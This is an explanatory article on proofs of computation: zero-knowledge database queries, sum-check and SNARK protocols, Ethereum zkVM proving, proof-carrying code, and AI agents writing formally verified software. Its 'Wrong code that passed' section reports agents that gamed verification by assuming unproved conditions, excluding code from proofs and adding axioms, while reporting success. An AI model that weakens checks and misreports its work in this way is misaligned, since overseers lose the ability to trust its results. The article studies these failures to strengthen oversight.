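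*qedb* (Botta, Bottoni and colleagues, 2025) does not use general-purpose succinct proofs, and its proof size does not depend on the size of the database. *VerfGraph* (2026) covers databases that store networks of linked items. Its proofs are under a megabyte and take milliseconds to check.

Proving an answer is still much slower than computing it, since an ordinary analytical database can usually run such queries over a million rows in under a second. An alternative is to prove the database software correct once. In *GenDB-V* (2026), AI agents developed a formally verified query engine that ran the TPC-H workload 2.21 to 4.01 times faster than DuckDB, a popular analytical database. A verified engine suits a company that runs its own database, but a remote user would still need evidence that the server had used it on the right data.

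### Answers that reveal too much

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the answer, but the answer itself can reveal a lot. In the table of employees, the average salary is 48,600, and the average for those under 40 is 43,250. Anyone who knows that there are five employees, four of them under 40, can calculate Lisa's salary as 5 × 48,600 − 4 × 43,250 = 70,000.

One remedy is to add random noise to the answers, and *PAC privacy* is a way to decide how much. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase borrowed from machine learning theory. In *PAC learning*, it describes a model that is probably about as accurate as the best in its class. PAC privacy instead limits an attacker's chance of approximately reconstructing the secret data. Formally, the data comes from a known distribution, the attacker sees the noisy result, and no attacker may come close enough to the data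 with probability above 1 − δ.

The data's owner sets the noise by running the calculation on many random samples and measuring how much the result varies. If the result is a single number with variance σ, adding Gaussian noise with variance σ/(2β) ensures that the noisy result carries at most β units of information about the data. Dividing β by four doubles the typical size of the noise.

The user cannot see whether the server added the right noise. Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *PAC to the Future*, have the server prove that it did, in two steps. The server first proves that it calculated the noise settings by the agreed method, and publishes a hash of them. It then proves that the result it returned includes noise with those settings. They tested this on averages and similar database statistics, and on two learning methods: K-means, which sorts data points into groups, and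 support vector machines, which find a boundary between two classes.

The experiments show that the method can work, but not that it is practical at scale. The K-means tests used 1,000 data points, and the paper reports the amount of computation in simulated processor steps, not seconds. The method also assumes that the user follows the protocol. In the version for learning methods, the user supplies the random numbers that determine the noise, so a dishonest user could send only zeros and get the exact result. The paper suggests generating the randomness inside the proof if users might cheat.

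### When an AI system cites records

Suppose an AI system tells a medical researcher that 412 patients at a hospital received a certain drug, and cites their records. If the hospital has published a commitment to its database, the system can attach proofs that the cited records are in it and that 412 is the correct result of the query. An invented record or a count that left out some patients would fail verification. The researcher has to get the commitment from the hospital, because an AI system that supplied its own could commit to a database of invented patients.

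The system could also run the wrong query. If the query counts prescriptions instead of patients, the proof is still valid, but the number does not answer the researcher's question. The researcher can find this specification gap only by reading the query. The proof also does not cover what the system writes about the records, such as a claim that the drug helped.

The data may also be false. Li and colleagues mention that Columbia University fell several places in a 2022 ranking after it emerged that some of the statistics it had submitted were wrong. A proof could have exposed statistics that did not match the university's committed records, but if the records were wrong too, a proof of the wrong statistics would still have been valid. Gu and colleagues therefore add an auditor, such as a regulator, who reads the raw database and checks that it is authentic and matches the published commitment.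 Each update needs a new commitment, so the auditor must also check what changed.

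## From 1985: proofs that a program was run as claimed

Systems such as vSQL treat a database query as a general computation and prove that the server ran it correctly. The theory behind such proofs dates from 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier sends a prover random challenges before accepting a claim. Their paper also introduced zero knowledge. László Babai proposed a similar model that year, in which the challenges are random numbers that everyone can see. Public challenges later made it possible to do without a live verifier.

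Interaction was more powerful than most researchers expected. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how a prover can convince a verifier of the exact number of valid ways to split a graph's points into three groups. This works even if the number is zero, a claim for which no general type of short certificate is known. They used a polynomial that equals 1 for every valid split and 0 for every invalid one. The number of valid splits is the sum of the polynomial over all possible splits, and their *sum-check protocol* verifies such sums.

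### Checking a sum without adding it up

Let g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 is kept. The prover claims that the values of g when x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 9. There are only four values (1, 1, 3 and 4), so a verifier could easily add them. With 30 variables there would be over a billion, but the protocol would take only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial.

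In round one, the prover adds up over y and leaves x open:

g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = (2x + 1) + (3x + 1) = 5x + 2

The prover sends 5x + 2. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. It then picks a random challenge from 0 to 100, say 3, and substitutes it for x, which gives 17. The prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 17, which is a claim about two values instead of four.

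In round two, the prover sends g(3, y) = 3y + 7. The verifier confirms that 7 + 10 = 17 and picks another challenge, say 5, where the polynomial equals 22. It then evaluates g once itself, gets g(3, 5) = 15 + 6 + 1 = 22, and accepts because the two values match.

Suppose the prover claims a total of 10 instead. It cannot send 5x + 2, because the verifier would get 9, so it has to send a different line, such as 6x + 2. At the challenge 3, this line gives 20, while the true value is 17. The prover's claim is still false, so in round two it has to send a line other than 3y + 7, such as 6y + 7. At the challenge 5, this line gives 37, but the verifier computes g(3, 5) = 22 and rejects.

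The false total is accepted only if one of the challenges falls where the prover's line meets the true line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so this happens in each round with probability at most 1/101. The soundness error over both rounds is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, with v variables, degree at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the bound is vd/p. Real systems calculate with far more than 101 numbers. With 2¹²⁸ numbers, 30 variables and degree 2, the error is below 2⁻¹²².

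### Delegating a computation

In the protocol for counting splits, even an honest prover may need an impractical amount of time, because it has to add up the polynomial over every possible split. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol in which a prover that can run a computation in a reasonable time can also prove the result in a reasonable time. The verifier does much less work than the prover.

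They describe the computation as a circuit whose layers consist of additions and multiplications, each taking two values from the layer below. Any value in a layer is then a sum over all pairs of values in the layer below, where the wiring determines which pair counts. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about the output layer into a claim about the layer below. Repeating this eventually produces a claim about the input, which the verifier has and can check itself.

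In a circuit with 100 layers of about a million operations each, naming a pair of values in a layer takes 40 zero-or-one variables. The protocol therefore needs about 40 rounds per layer, or 4,000 rounds for all 100 million operations. The verifier saves work only if the circuit has few layers and its wiring is regular enough to evaluate quickly. If every step of a computation waits for the previous one, the circuit has as many layers as steps, and the protocol saves the verifier no work.

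This protocol needs no cryptographic assumptions, so it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Most later systems trade this guarantee for shorter proofs that cover any program.

### From a program run to a short proof

A *succinct proof* (often called a SNARK) starts from a record of the program's run. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), a paper on attacks against blockchains, describes this record as a table with a row for each clock cycle of a processor and a column for each register. The prover must show that every row follows from the one before by the processor's rules.

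Take a program with a single register that starts at 1 and repeatedly doubles the number and adds 1. After three steps the table contains 1, 3, 7 and 15. The prover finds the polynomial T of degree 3 with T(0) = 1, T(1) = 3, T(2) = 7 and T(3) = 15, again modulo 101. The program's rule says that T(X + 1) − 2T(X) − 1 must be zero for X = 0, 1 and 2. A polynomial with these three zeros is a multiple of X(X − 1)(X − 2), so the prover can supply a quotient Q for which

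T(X + 1) − 2T(X) − 1 = Q · X(X − 1)(X − 2)

For this table, Q is the constant 67. The verifier tests the equation at a random point, say X = 10, where T(10) = 48 and T(11) = 59. The left side is 59 − 96 − 1 = −38, which is 63 modulo 101. The right side is 67 × 720, which is also 63 modulo 101.

Suppose the prover's table contains 1, 3, 8 and 17 instead. At X = 1 the left side is 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, but the right side is zero whatever Q is. The two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than 3 of the 101 points. Similar equations tie the first row to the program's input and the last row to its output. A real table can have billions of rows, but the verifier tests its equations at only a few random points.

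The prover sends a commitment to T before it learns which point the verifier has chosen, so that it cannot adapt T to that point. In 1992 Joe Kilian used Merkle's hash trees to make this commitment. The prover evaluates T at many points, builds a hash tree over the results, sends the root, and later reveals only the values that the verifier asks for. Other systems commit to the polynomial with elliptic curves, which much of today's encryption also uses, or with *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

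The last step removes the live verifier. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had the idea in 1986, and Micali applied it to proofs of computation in 1994. The prover calculates each challenge by hashing the claim and everything it has sent so far. In the sum-check example, a hash of g, the total 9 and the polynomial 5x + 2 would replace the random 3. Changing the polynomial changes the hash, so the prover cannot tailor the polynomial to the challenge. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check at any time.

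However, a prover working alone can retry without anyone seeing the failures. With a soundness error of 2/101, it would need about 50 attempts to find a false proof that passes. Designers therefore aim for 100 or 128 *bits* of security, meaning a forger would need around 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ attempts. The hash must also cover every relevant message. In 2022 Trail of Bits disclosed that several proof libraries had left something out of the hash, which allowed false proofs.

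Researchers at Microsoft and IBM presented Pinocchio, an early practical system, in 2013. Its proofs were 288 bytes long and took about 10 milliseconds to check, however long the computation was. But each program needed its own setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

### The cost of a proof in 2026

Developers now mostly use a *zkVM*, which runs ordinary compiled programs and outputs a succinct proof of the run. *Jolt*, by Arun, Setty and Thaler, defines a zkVM as a succinct proof system for computations written in the machine language of a particular processor. Most zkVMs use RISC-V, an open processor design. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge, but not every zkVM provides it.

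The main obstacle is *prover overhead*, the amount of computation needed to run a program with a proof divided by the amount needed without one. *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, from a16z crypto, a technology investor that also develops Jolt, puts the overhead of Jolt's newest version at roughly 10,000, down from millions four years earlier. At that rate, one second of ordinary computing takes almost three hours to prove. This version proves over 2 million processor cycles per second on a laptop, or over 10 million with the laptop's graphics chip, and needs about 200 bytes of memory per cycle. Its proofs are under 100 kB, while those of other zkVMs designed to resist quantum computers range from over 200 kB to about 600 kB or more. These are the developer's own figures.

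Academic measurements show that the overhead depends heavily on the program, so a single figure can be far off for any particular one. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) describes a program that searches for good investment portfolios. Evaluating the candidate portfolios takes 17% of the program's time on an ordinary processor but 74% of its cycles in the zkVM. Hashing's share falls from 40% to 0.4%, probably because zkVMs have special circuits for it.

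The same paper reports a proof of about 223 kB and a second proof, of a type called Groth16, that shows the first is valid in only 260 bytes. The smaller proof is convenient where storage is expensive, but it relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, and on a secret setup like Pinocchio's.

Checking a proof is usually quick. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) used the zkVM RISC Zero to prove calculations such as a product's carbon footprint. Checking took between 0.04 seconds for a process with one activity and 0.73 seconds for a combined proof of 30. In one test, generating the proof took 99.6% of the total running time.

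### Proving Ethereum blocks in real time

The largest public effort to make such proofs practical comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions to its shared ledger every 12 seconds. Thousands of computers called *validators* re-run every transaction to check each block. If one machine produced a proof that the transactions were run correctly, the others would only have to check the proof. In *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution*, Neuder (2026) describes this change as part of Ethereum's roadmap, but warns that validators would still have to download the larger blocks it makes possible.

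*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) set out the Ethereum Foundation's definition of real-time proving. A zkVM must prove at least 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, because sending data across the network takes up to about 1.5 of the 12 seconds between blocks. The hardware may cost at most $100,000 and draw at most 10 kW, so that someone could run it at home. The proof must be no larger than 300 KiB, have 128 bits of security and require no secret setup. At these limits, a proof would cost about two cents, with less than one cent for electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and slightly more than one for hardware that lasts three years.

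By December 2025 the speed target had nearly been met. The time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost by a factor of 45, according to Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*. zkVMs were proving 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the intended hardware. The Foundation then turned to security, asking developers for 100 bits of provable security and proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, and for the full 128 bits and 300 KiB by the end of 2026. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the second deadline to early December.

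In October 2026 a Foundation engineer tested the zkVM OpenVM on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that each proof took six to seven seconds on eight high-end graphics cards and that the trial had produced more than 36,000. The engineer still advised validators to keep re-running the transactions and not to base decisions on the proofs.

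Some blocks are harder to prove than typical ones. Ethereum charges for operations according to the work of running them, but some take little work to run and a lot to prove. *Unaligned Incentives* examines how an attacker could exploit this mismatch to overload provers. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* estimates how much proving time each type of operation adds, so that a network can limit it. The Ethereum Foundation has also found blocks that exceed the memory limits built into some zkVMs, a problem that extra hardware cannot fix. Some blocks were still making a prover run out of memory in July 2026, according to the notes of a developers' meeting (*L1-zkEVM breakout #06, July 8, 2026*).

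### Conjectures behind the security estimates

A prover can use a hash tree to commit to any list of numbers, including one that does not come from a low-degree polynomial. The verifier therefore has to test the list, and researchers have had to revise their estimates of how well the test works.

Suppose an honest list contains the values of a polynomial with k coefficients at n = 4k points, so the ratio ρ = k/n is 1/4. If a false list differs from every honest one in more than a fraction θ of its positions, a random look-up misses the differences with probability less than 1 − θ. To save work, the verifier tests random combinations f + zg instead of testing the lists f and g separately. This is safe if there is a *proximity gap*, which means roughly that if enough of the combinations are close to honest lists, then so are f and g (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025, *On Proximity Gaps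 for Reed–Solomon Codes*).

The number of look-ups needed depends on how large θ can be while this property holds. Researchers have proved the property for θ up to about 1 − √ρ, which is 1/2 in this example. Each look-up then halves the prover's chance of escaping detection, so 100 bits of security take about 100 look-ups. Many designers relied on a conjecture that the property holds for θ almost up to 1 − ρ, which is 3/4 here. Each look-up would then cut that chance to about a quarter, and about 50 would be enough. Since look-ups make up much of the proof, relying on the conjecture made proofs considerably shorter.

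*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved this conjecture and two related ones. It proposed weaker versions, but also showed that proving these in a strong enough form would answer a hard question in the theory of error-correcting codes. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, April 2026) gave a simple counterexample for a family of lists much like those that real proof systems use. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) worked out a detailed proof from an earlier sketch by two of the three researchers who found that counterexample.

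These counterexamples apply only near the upper limit of 1 − ρ, and a wide range of θ between the proven and disproved values is still open. The Ethereum Foundation has announced a million-dollar prize for settling it. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) survey the open questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. They updated their estimates of possible attacks in July. *Pinning* (Shaw, 2026) uses Lean to check results about a closely related threshold, apparently with help from many AI agents, but lists parts of the problem as still open.

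Kadianakis says that, in practice, a system advertised with 100 bits of security may have only 80. A forger would then need about 2⁸⁰ attempts, which is still a huge number but about a million times fewer than advertised. The Foundation now counts only provable security and has published soundcalc, a program that calculates it in the same way for every zkVM.

Jolt's developers avoid this problem by using lattices to commit to polynomials. They also argue that hash-based systems lose security on long computations, because their soundness error grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a billion steps and 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, the loss is 30 bits. Jolt uses the sum-check protocol, so its error grows with the number of rounds, which is only about 30.

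But lattices carry their own risk. In late November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-assisted attack on lattice cryptography. The attack has no practical consequences yet, but the company said it lowers its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". Jolt relies on a structured lattice problem. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and did not name the systems affected. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A break would make new proofs worthless, though checks made before it would still stand. The discoveries therefore give users of succinct proofs a reason to prefer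 software that can switch to a different kind of commitment.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

Researchers have long known that the Fiat–Shamir method is sound if the hash function behaves like a random function. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and theorists had constructed artificial protocols in which this difference allows false proofs. Most practitioners did not worry, because nobody would use such a protocol.

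In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same weakness in a standard protocol based on the 2008 delegation method. For every choice of hash function, they could construct a computation for which a false result passes the check. They could also turn any circuit into another that always gives the same outputs, but for which they could prove an output of their choice. Whether such a proof is trustworthy therefore depends on the program's code, not only on what the program computes.

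The attack needs a specially constructed program, so it is less of a threat when the user picks a program before the prover gets involved. It is more worrying when an untrusted AI system writes the program and then also supplies the proof that it ran the program as claimed.

### Bugs in the provers and verifiers

A zkVM can contain programming mistakes even if its mathematics is sound. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and on a trusted simulator and reports any disagreement. It also simulates a dishonest prover by introducing a fault into a run and testing whether the verifier still accepts the proof. The security firm found seven bugs in three zkVMs (SP1, Pico and OpenVM), but none of the bugs led the verifier to accept a false result. The tool also reproduced a known flaw in RISC Zero, since fixed, that could lead the verifier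 to accept a false result because a dishonest prover could invent the values that a program reads from memory.

Three of the new bugs were failures of completeness. In RISC-V, for instance, one register is always zero, and programs write to it to discard a result. Two zkVMs could not prove a program that added 7 and 3 and discarded the sum. Such a bug would not let anyone steal money, but if Ethereum required proofs, a valid block could halt the network.

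Formal verification does not yet cover all of this. The companies Succinct and Nethermind formally verified the core of SP1 Hypercube, proving that its rules accept only correct executions of each processor instruction. They did not try to prove completeness, meaning that every correct run has a proof, and SP1 Hypercube turned out to have a completeness bug. The Ethereum Foundation aims for bug-free zkVMs by 2027. Gold proposes that, until then, validators check several proofs of each block, say three, from different zkVMs running different versions of the Ethereum software. A false block would then get through only if all of these systems failed on it.

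### The wrong program, run correctly

Like any proof of a run, a succinct proof is valid even if the program is wrong. If the user of the toy program wanted powers of two and the added 1 was a mistake, the prover could still honestly prove that the result is 15, although the user wanted 8.

The mistake may also be in a library that the program uses. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reported a critical flaw in an OpenVM library that programs use to check digital signatures and other proofs. The library did not test whether a value from the prover had a required property, so a dishonest prover could make checks pass that should have failed. OpenVM's proof system worked correctly, and certified runs of the faulty library. The mistake resembles the missing test in LEDA's checker for matchings.

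An AI auditor called zkao found the flaw in a scan that took more than nine and a half hours. Earlier scans with general-purpose models had produced only findings that nobody could exploit. Human researchers confirmed the result, and OpenVM fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

The user also has to know which program the proof is about. RISC Zero identifies each compiled program by a short value called an *ImageId*. A user who has the source code can compile it and compare the values. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes linking a compiled program to its source by running the compiler inside a zkVM. For C files of 0.14 to 83 kB, the proofs were 0.2 to 114 MB and took 48 to 69 seconds to check. Recompiling files of this size with an ordinary compiler is much faster than checking the proof, so such a proof is useful mainly to someone who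 cannot recompile the source, perhaps because it is secret.

When an AI agent returns the result of a long simulation, a succinct proof can rule out that the agent invented the numbers or skipped part of the run. The user still has to find out whether the simulation models the right thing and whether its code is correct. Proofs about the code itself can establish whether it is correct, provided that someone has written down what it should do.

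## From 1996: code that comes with a proof

A proof about a program itself covers every input, so the user has to check it only once, whereas a succinct proof of a run covers only that run's input. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) showed how a supplier can send a proof about a program with the program. They called the result *proof-carrying code*.

Their test case was the packet filter, a small program that selects which incoming network packets to pass to an application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). But a single stray write there can crash the whole machine, so operating systems used to check every memory access while the filter ran, which slowed it down.

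### A read past the end of a packet

The receiver first publishes a *safety policy*. It contains a method for deriving from any program the condition that the supplier must prove. It also gives the axioms the proof may use and a precondition, which is what the receiver promises about the machine when the program starts. For packet filters, the precondition is roughly that the packet has n bytes, n is at least 64, and the filter may read byte i whenever 0 ≤ i < n.

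One of Necula and Lee's filters looks for a port number, whose position depends on the length of an earlier header. The last four bits of byte 14 give that length. In simplified form, the filter does this:

1. x = packet[14]
2. z = 4 × (x mod 16) + 16
3. answer = packet[z]

The receiver works backwards from the last line. Line 3 reads byte z, so the condition starts as 0 ≤ z < n. Line 2 determines z, so the receiver replaces z with 4 × (x mod 16) + 16. Line 1 replaces x with packet[14] and adds a condition for its own read. The supplier must now prove that every packet of at least 64 bytes satisfies

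14 < n and 4 × (packet[14] mod 16) + 16 < n

The first part follows from the precondition, but the second is false for some packets. If the last four bits of byte 14 are all ones, then z = 4 × 15 + 16 = 76, which is past the end of a 64-byte packet. Most real packets have a 5 in those bits, so ordinary tests would probably miss the fault, but an attacker could send a 15.

No valid proof exists for this program, so before the last line the supplier has to add one that rejects the packet if z ≥ n. The receiver's method then turns the second part into "if z < n, then 0 ≤ z < n". This is easy to prove, because z is at least 16.

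The receiver computes the condition from the code it receives. If someone alters the code on the way, the condition usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. An altered program that still passes is safe, though it may be useless. For example, a filter that picks out the wrong port still satisfies the policy, because the policy covers only memory, reserved registers and termination.

The four filters had 8 to 47 instructions. Each took up about a kilobyte or less with its proof, and checking took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The standard filters of the time ran in an interpreter and were about ten times slower than these four. The port filter's speed made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee measured. The core of their proof checker was about five pages of C.

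None of the filters contained a loop. A program with a loop needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, because the receiver cannot work backwards through an unknown number of passes. Finding invariants is a large part of the work of verifying programs.

Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) extended the method to Java with a compiler that outputs machine code and a proof that the code respects Java's typing rules. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* later described a proof-carrying code system with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines.

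### What full correctness used to cost

Safety policies like these require little of a program. Two projects in the 2000s went further and proved that programs do exactly what they should. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, comes with a theorem that, for every program it compiles, the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. The theorem also reduces the trusted base of other verified programs. The work took about three person-years.

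Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the first full proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, in 2009. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20 and ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL. At that rate, a person verifies a little over 400 lines of C a year, which is why few companies tried such proofs.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

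An untrusted AI system can also supply proof-carrying code. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, built its Safeguarded AI programme on this idea in 2024 under David Dalrymple. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out the theory, which has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides a proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

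ARIA wanted to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", which would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in one application at a time. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024) mentions balancing electricity grids and improving clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

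The plan changed as general AI models improved. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had exceeded expectations, so the programme no longer needed a team to train specialised ones. His successor, Nora Ammann, set out a new thesis in May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). It moved the £18 million set aside for that training into open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write specifications and proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first application.

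Ammann cites a precedent from cybersecurity, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once travelled over dedicated wires. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme has a budget of £59 million, and its 2026 funding call pays some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them.

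### How well AI writes verified code

Researchers measure this mostly in three languages. The tools for Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, search for proofs automatically once the programmer supplies invariants and other hints. In Lean, the programmer writes more of the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave general-purpose models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. Most tasks needed a single function, and a model usually had five attempts, receiving the checker's error messages after each failure. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

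They also reported that success on an older, easier test, in which models only fill in missing hints for Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Real programs consist of many functions whose proofs depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) therefore tests agents on 43 Lean projects built from existing software, averaging 17 functions and 63 specifications each. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write all the code and prove all the specifications. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, but those it missed tended to depend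 on the same few invariants, which it had not found. For ten projects, no model succeeded in either this test or an easier one that supplied the code. The two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might eliminate some failures.

In five cases, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The simpler code met every specification but was slower.

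### Verified versions of real software

Larger projects had more time and human guidance. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software written in SPARK, a language for high-integrity systems. The collection has nearly 78,000 lines, and AI agents wrote all but one small module. An automatic tool proved 49,280 conditions about the code. For most modules, including all the network protocols, the proofs establish only that the program never crashes from errors such as reading outside an array. For a few basic components that agents wrote, such as the code for the encryption standard AES, the proofs also establish that the code computes the right result.

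Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees for the AI models. One of them, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates the saving at a factor of 20 to 40, but he bases this on a single comparison.

The most ambitious example is a proof about xv6, an operating system used for teaching at MIT. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, not far short of seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they directed agents running Claude Code to write the proof, which took 102 days. The proof has 1.6 million lines, and the proof assistant Rocq checks them all. It applies to the machine code, so the compiler is not in the trusted base, and it covers several processor cores working at once and power failures at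 any moment. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages.

The work uncovered ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in a program that comes with it. Some of the bugs could crash the system. Another could leave part of the disk unusable until the next restart if two processes deleted and created files at the same time.

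The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is loose, because the theorems differ and the 102 days do not count the agents' work, but the fall in human effort is still very large. The agents were good at proofs once the goal was precise, but poor at inventing the right abstractions. Several times an agent produced lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and restate the task. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had earlier similarly concluded that Claude Code could complete many hard proof steps but needed a human project manager.

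Other projects start from software already in use. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses agents to search for a faster version of a program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the new version must also reproduce any bugs in the original. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, is working with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code.

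### Wrong code that passed

Developers used a general-purpose AI to convert zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). Two functions that just copy their input would satisfy this too. The theorem also does not cover files that the library did not compress, such as one made by an attacker. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes how another AI agent attacked the library with 105 million test runs and found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One, in a part that nobody had written a specification for, let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

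In Philipp's collection, an agent swapped two inputs when it calculated the secret keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The tool proved every condition it had, but none of them concerned the order of the inputs. Two copies of the program would have made the same mistake, so they could still have communicated with each other. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

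The agents also exploited weak checks. When one of them could not prove some conditions, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agents began to exclude code from the proof instead. In the xv6 project, one agent changed the system's code and added an axiom to get past a bug it had not recognised. Dalrymple expects proof checking to give AI systems feedback that is hard to cheat, since a proof has to cover all cases. That seems right about the proofs, but the agents cheated by changing what they had to prove, so someone has to keep the specification and the list of permitted axioms where the agents cannot edit them.

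A specification can also be empty without anyone cheating. The xv6 researchers had a theorem that files survive a power failure, but an agent told them that the theorem assumed a fresh disk after every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. To understand the most general version of their final theorem, a reader has to understand 6,660 lines of definitions, about as many as in xv6 itself, plus a separate model of the processor, the official one for RISC-V, which turned out to have a bug.

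AI systems can also write specifications, but not very reliably. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write only the specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. It tested the specifications on contest data, including inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models on 51% to 58%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

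The paper illustrates the possible errors with a simple search task, finding the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from 0, the correct answer is 1, but a specification that requires only a position containing 20 also accepts 3. When another language model judged the specifications instead of the tests, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests found.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

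*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that proofs are necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. A proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a capable AI system may act differently in others.

Critics object that the guarantee holds only inside the model, and that the physical world is too complex to model well enough. A hospital or a power grid has no official description on which to base a model, and the xv6 project shows that modeling can go wrong even for a processor, which does have one. RISC-V processors are supposed to start in a mode in which the operating system must do some of the bookkeeping for memory. The emulator that developers had used to test xv6 starts in a different mode, so xv6 worked there but would have failed on hardware that follows the standard.

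The critics also object that nobody has a formal definition of harm or fair treatment, and that people disagree about which risks are acceptable. Philipp had a smaller version of this problem with a messaging program, where no proof could show that the interface was smooth or pleasant to look at.

The advocates have partial answers. People can test a model against reality. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator and two processors, then proved that their model could produce the same results. Ammann proposes monitors that compare observations with the model during use and raise an alarm when they disagree. She also wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions in specifications, and methods for combining the preferences of everyone affected. These last proposals are still research goals. ARIA has also cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems,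 though it attributes this to the speed of AI progress and not to any failure of modelling.

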